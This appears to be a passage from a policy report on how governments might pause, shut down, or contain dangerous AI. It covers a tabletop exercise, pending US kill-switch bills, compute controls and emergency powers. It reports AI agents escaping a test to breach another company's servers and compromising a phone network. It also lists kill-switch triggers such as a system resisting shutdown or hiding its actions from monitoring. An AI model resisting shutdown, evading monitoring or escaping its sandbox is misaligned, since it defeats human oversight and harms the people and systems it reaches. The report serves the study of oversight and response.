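The players had much more trouble with shutdowns. In all four runs they doubted whether the government could switch off robots and vehicles at scale, and they did not know which systems to disconnect first. With no better option, they started from the government's standard list of critical sectors. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. The two governments announced such a channel over a year later. In one run someone pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so officials might be unable to coordinate.

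Two of the groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement on it. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Both groups agreed, however, that the government should prepare its messages in advance.

The players had an easier task in one respect because they received a definite answer about the culprit after a week. Without it, they might have spent months choosing between incompatible plans. They also faced an extreme version of the danger, and four short meetings cannot show how a real government would behave. The meetings are better evidence of what experienced people found missing when they had to make decisions.

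### Bills before Congress in December 2026

In December 2026, the US still had no law designed to let the government pause or switch off commercial AI. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of three Senate bills had a timetable for a vote. The main proposals were still stalled in the weeks before the new Congress.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress |
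|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must build a switch and decide when to use it | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI, permanent ban on superintelligence, new federal department | In committee in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules on audits and incident reports, with limits on state rules | Introduced in the House, under revision |

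Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to speed up the second bill by asking for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected that the requirement might apply to search engines and the software doctors use for prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the question, but Kennedy refused because it would cause further delay.

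The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act originally wanted to stop states from adding their own duties. On 19 November one of them, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but the new text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Democrats will have more power in January, but not enough to make law alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. That many might do so after a disaster, but without one, a bill that Trump opposes is unlikely to become law.

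### A pause

A developer can pause its own work within hours, as OpenAI did in September, but its rivals may carry on. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Trump's Executive Order 14409 ruled out compulsory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

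The ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would include a compulsory pause. In the House version, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. That could take a long time. After the September 2001 attacks, almost eighteen months passed before the new Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies.

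The bill's definition of the pause also creates two risks. Companies could not modify or fine-tune the systems it covered, so a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model might be unable to train the flaw away unless regulators made an exception. The pause would end only when the department had its staff, so the Senate could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to confirm officials. Meanwhile, people would keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and developers abroad could keep training new ones.

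### Compulsory shutdown

A shutdown affects models already in use, so it could stop an attack that runs through a developer's own servers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could give orders after any of four kinds of incident:

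- the system resists a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

A company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would then have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A mistaken order might therefore last a week before the department had to answer the company's objections.

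The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day. That would ruin the smallest companies covered, which earn about $1.4 million a day from the system. But a company that earns $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) would lose less by paying the fine than by switching everything off. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more to a company that size than the fine.

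Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so the proposal was ready before the incident became public. The bill might not cover that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. A government lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled by the time the agents reached another company's servers.

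Sudden shutdowns could themselves do great harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that businesses that depend on a model would have to continue without it. The bill makes the department consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version. The risk of abuse is harder to remove. Many ordinary malfunctions involve a goal that nobody intended, so an administration in a dispute with a developer could use one as a pretext for a shutdown. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic in April.

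The European Union has a stronger legal basis for responding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. But a recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Control of computing power

A government that cannot control AI software directly can try to control the chips it runs on. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in the Sanders and Casar bill, and a single chip would need nearly 800 years. An official trying to find a training run of that size would therefore look for buildings full of chips.

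Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. A criminal with an open-weight model may need only one server, and a group could spread the work over rented machines in several countries. Controls on computing power are therefore much better suited to preventing the next generation of models than to stopping an attack by a current one.

American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad, and sanctions law can stop cloud companies from serving particular foreigners. Neither gives the government general control of domestic data centres. A cloud company can close a suspicious account within minutes under its own terms of service, which is probably the fastest lawful measure available. If the government ordered cloud companies to watch all their customers for dangerous work, it would also learn a lot about what businesses, journalists and political opponents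 do with their computers.

### State control of companies

Wasil and colleagues expected nationalisation in their first scenario, but a president would have trouble doing it alone. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president make a company fill government orders before those of other customers, but not take over the company. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so.

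The government can move quickly when a law already gives it the power to act. Congress gave regulators new powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008, and regulators took control of both that September. Both companies were still under government control in 2025. A takeover that starts as a rescue can last much longer than the emergency, partly because people disagree about how to end it.

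Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department could withdraw companies' permission to operate and the government could confiscate assets connected with violations, but the bill would not nationalise the companies, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Confiscating a company's computers would not bring back weights it had already published. The government also could not compel the staff to stay, though it would need their knowledge to run the systems safely.

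Wasil and colleagues also describe a company whose AI could let its leaders overpower the government. Nationalisation would remove that danger by putting the same system under the president's control. This would be reassuring only if courts and legislators could still inspect and restrain the president's use of it. They would have to settle how to do so before nationalisation, because secrecy would be greatest during the crisis.

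### Emergency powers

An American president can unlock more than a hundred special powers by signing a proclamation of national emergency. Congress wrote nearly all of them before modern AI existed. If the president declares an emergency on the grid, the energy secretary can give orders to electricity companies for up to 15 days at a time. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the Communications Act of 1934 lets him shut down wire communications, though lawyers disagree about how far this power extends to the internet.

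Disconnecting networks could slow an attacker who uses an open-weight model, because it works whatever software the attacker is running. It would also stop hospitals from downloading software fixes and families from finding out what had happened. It might not calm a revolt either. Egypt's government cut off most of the internet for five days during the protests of January 2011, but the crowds grew, and the president resigned two weeks after the shutdown began.

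Emergency powers take effect fastest and are the hardest to take back. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and successive US presidents renewed it for more than four decades. Britain has tighter limits. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if something disrupts the supply of money, food, water or energy. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones.

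### Repairing the systems hit

Repair needs the least new law because a bank or water company can fix its own equipment without permission. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw but can only advise most private companies. With a court's permission, the government can sometimes act directly on private systems. In April 2021, the FBI removed hackers' software from hundreds of private email servers whose owners had not removed it.

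Some services can return within hours if their owners have clean backups, while others may take months. Services can still be repaired when attackers have open-weight models, and defenders can use these models too. But an attacker who still has the model can attack again, so restoring the old system without fixing the flaw risks a second failure. Repair also does the least damage to governance. Officials still have to decide who gets scarce engineers first, and people who wait much longer than others will want to know why.

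Good backups also make the harsher measures easier to use. An official who knows that hospitals can manage without an AI system for a week will hesitate less before switching it off.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already reached a given number of people. Society can *avoid* harmful uses, *defend* against attempted misuse so that it does no initial harm, or *remedy* the initial harm so that it does not grow.

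Their scheme fits a simple formula. If attackers make *n* serious attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success does damage *D*, the expected damage is

*H* = *n* × *p* × *D*.

If attackers make twenty attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success and $10 billion of damage when it succeeds, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If avoidance measures cut the number of attempts by 30%, defences cut the chance of success by 30%, and remedies cut the damage by 30%, the loss falls to about $3.4 billion. If an open-weight model makes the avoidance measures useless, the other two still reduce the loss to $4.9 billion. In practice the three affect one another, since an attacker who hopes for chaos has less reason to strike a country that recovers quickly.

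### A week without payments

Suppose an attack disables, for a week, the companies that process a country's card payments and bank transfers. Everyone's money is still in the bank, but nobody can move it.

| Approach | Possible measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Vet the users of models that can attack networks, close suspicious accounts, prosecute attackers | An open-weight model has no account to close |
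| Defend | Mend flaws quickly, separate payment systems from office computers, use two networks | Both networks may depend on one supplier |
| Remedy | Use cash, offline card payments and shop credit, postpone bills, restore backups | Somebody has to bear the losses |

A small version of this happened on 8 July 2022, when the network of the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers failed. Debit card payments stopped across the country for most of the day because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers. Many shops stayed open by taking credit cards and cash. Interac later arranged for a second supplier as a defence against similar failures.

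The cash people keep at home would not last a week. A town of 10,000 households that each spend $60 a day on food, fuel and medicine would need $4.2 million for seven days. If they have an average of $100 at home, their cash covers less than two days' shopping unless shops put it back into circulation, for instance by paying wages in notes. Some families would have no cash at all. The Dutch central bank advises people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, which it considers enough for three days.

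Credit could cover most of the rest. If shops recorded what customers took and 3% of the week's bill went unpaid, the loss would be $126,000, or $12.60 per household. A government could promise in advance to cover such losses. Shops would then have less reason to close on the Tuesday, so hungry people would have less reason to break in.

Ireland managed for much longer in 1970, when a labour dispute closed its main banks for more than six months. People kept writing cheques that no bank could process, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. The comparison is limited because a paper cheque needs no network, and notes and coins stayed in use. Staff at a supermarket with self-service tills know much less about their customers, and the tills may have failed too.

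Reopening the banks is also dangerous, since people who have just spent a week without their money may withdraw all of it. On 6 March 1933, during a wave of bank runs, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for a week. He relied on a First World War law that gave him doubtful authority to do so, but Congress approved his action three days later. The night before the first banks reopened, he explained on the radio in plain words which ones would open and why they were safe. Within two weeks, Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had been hoarding. Roosevelt could choose the reopening date, but after a cyberattack it would depend on how quickly engineers restored the banks' systems. If a president announced a date and the banks didn't reopen by then, the delay might cause a run.
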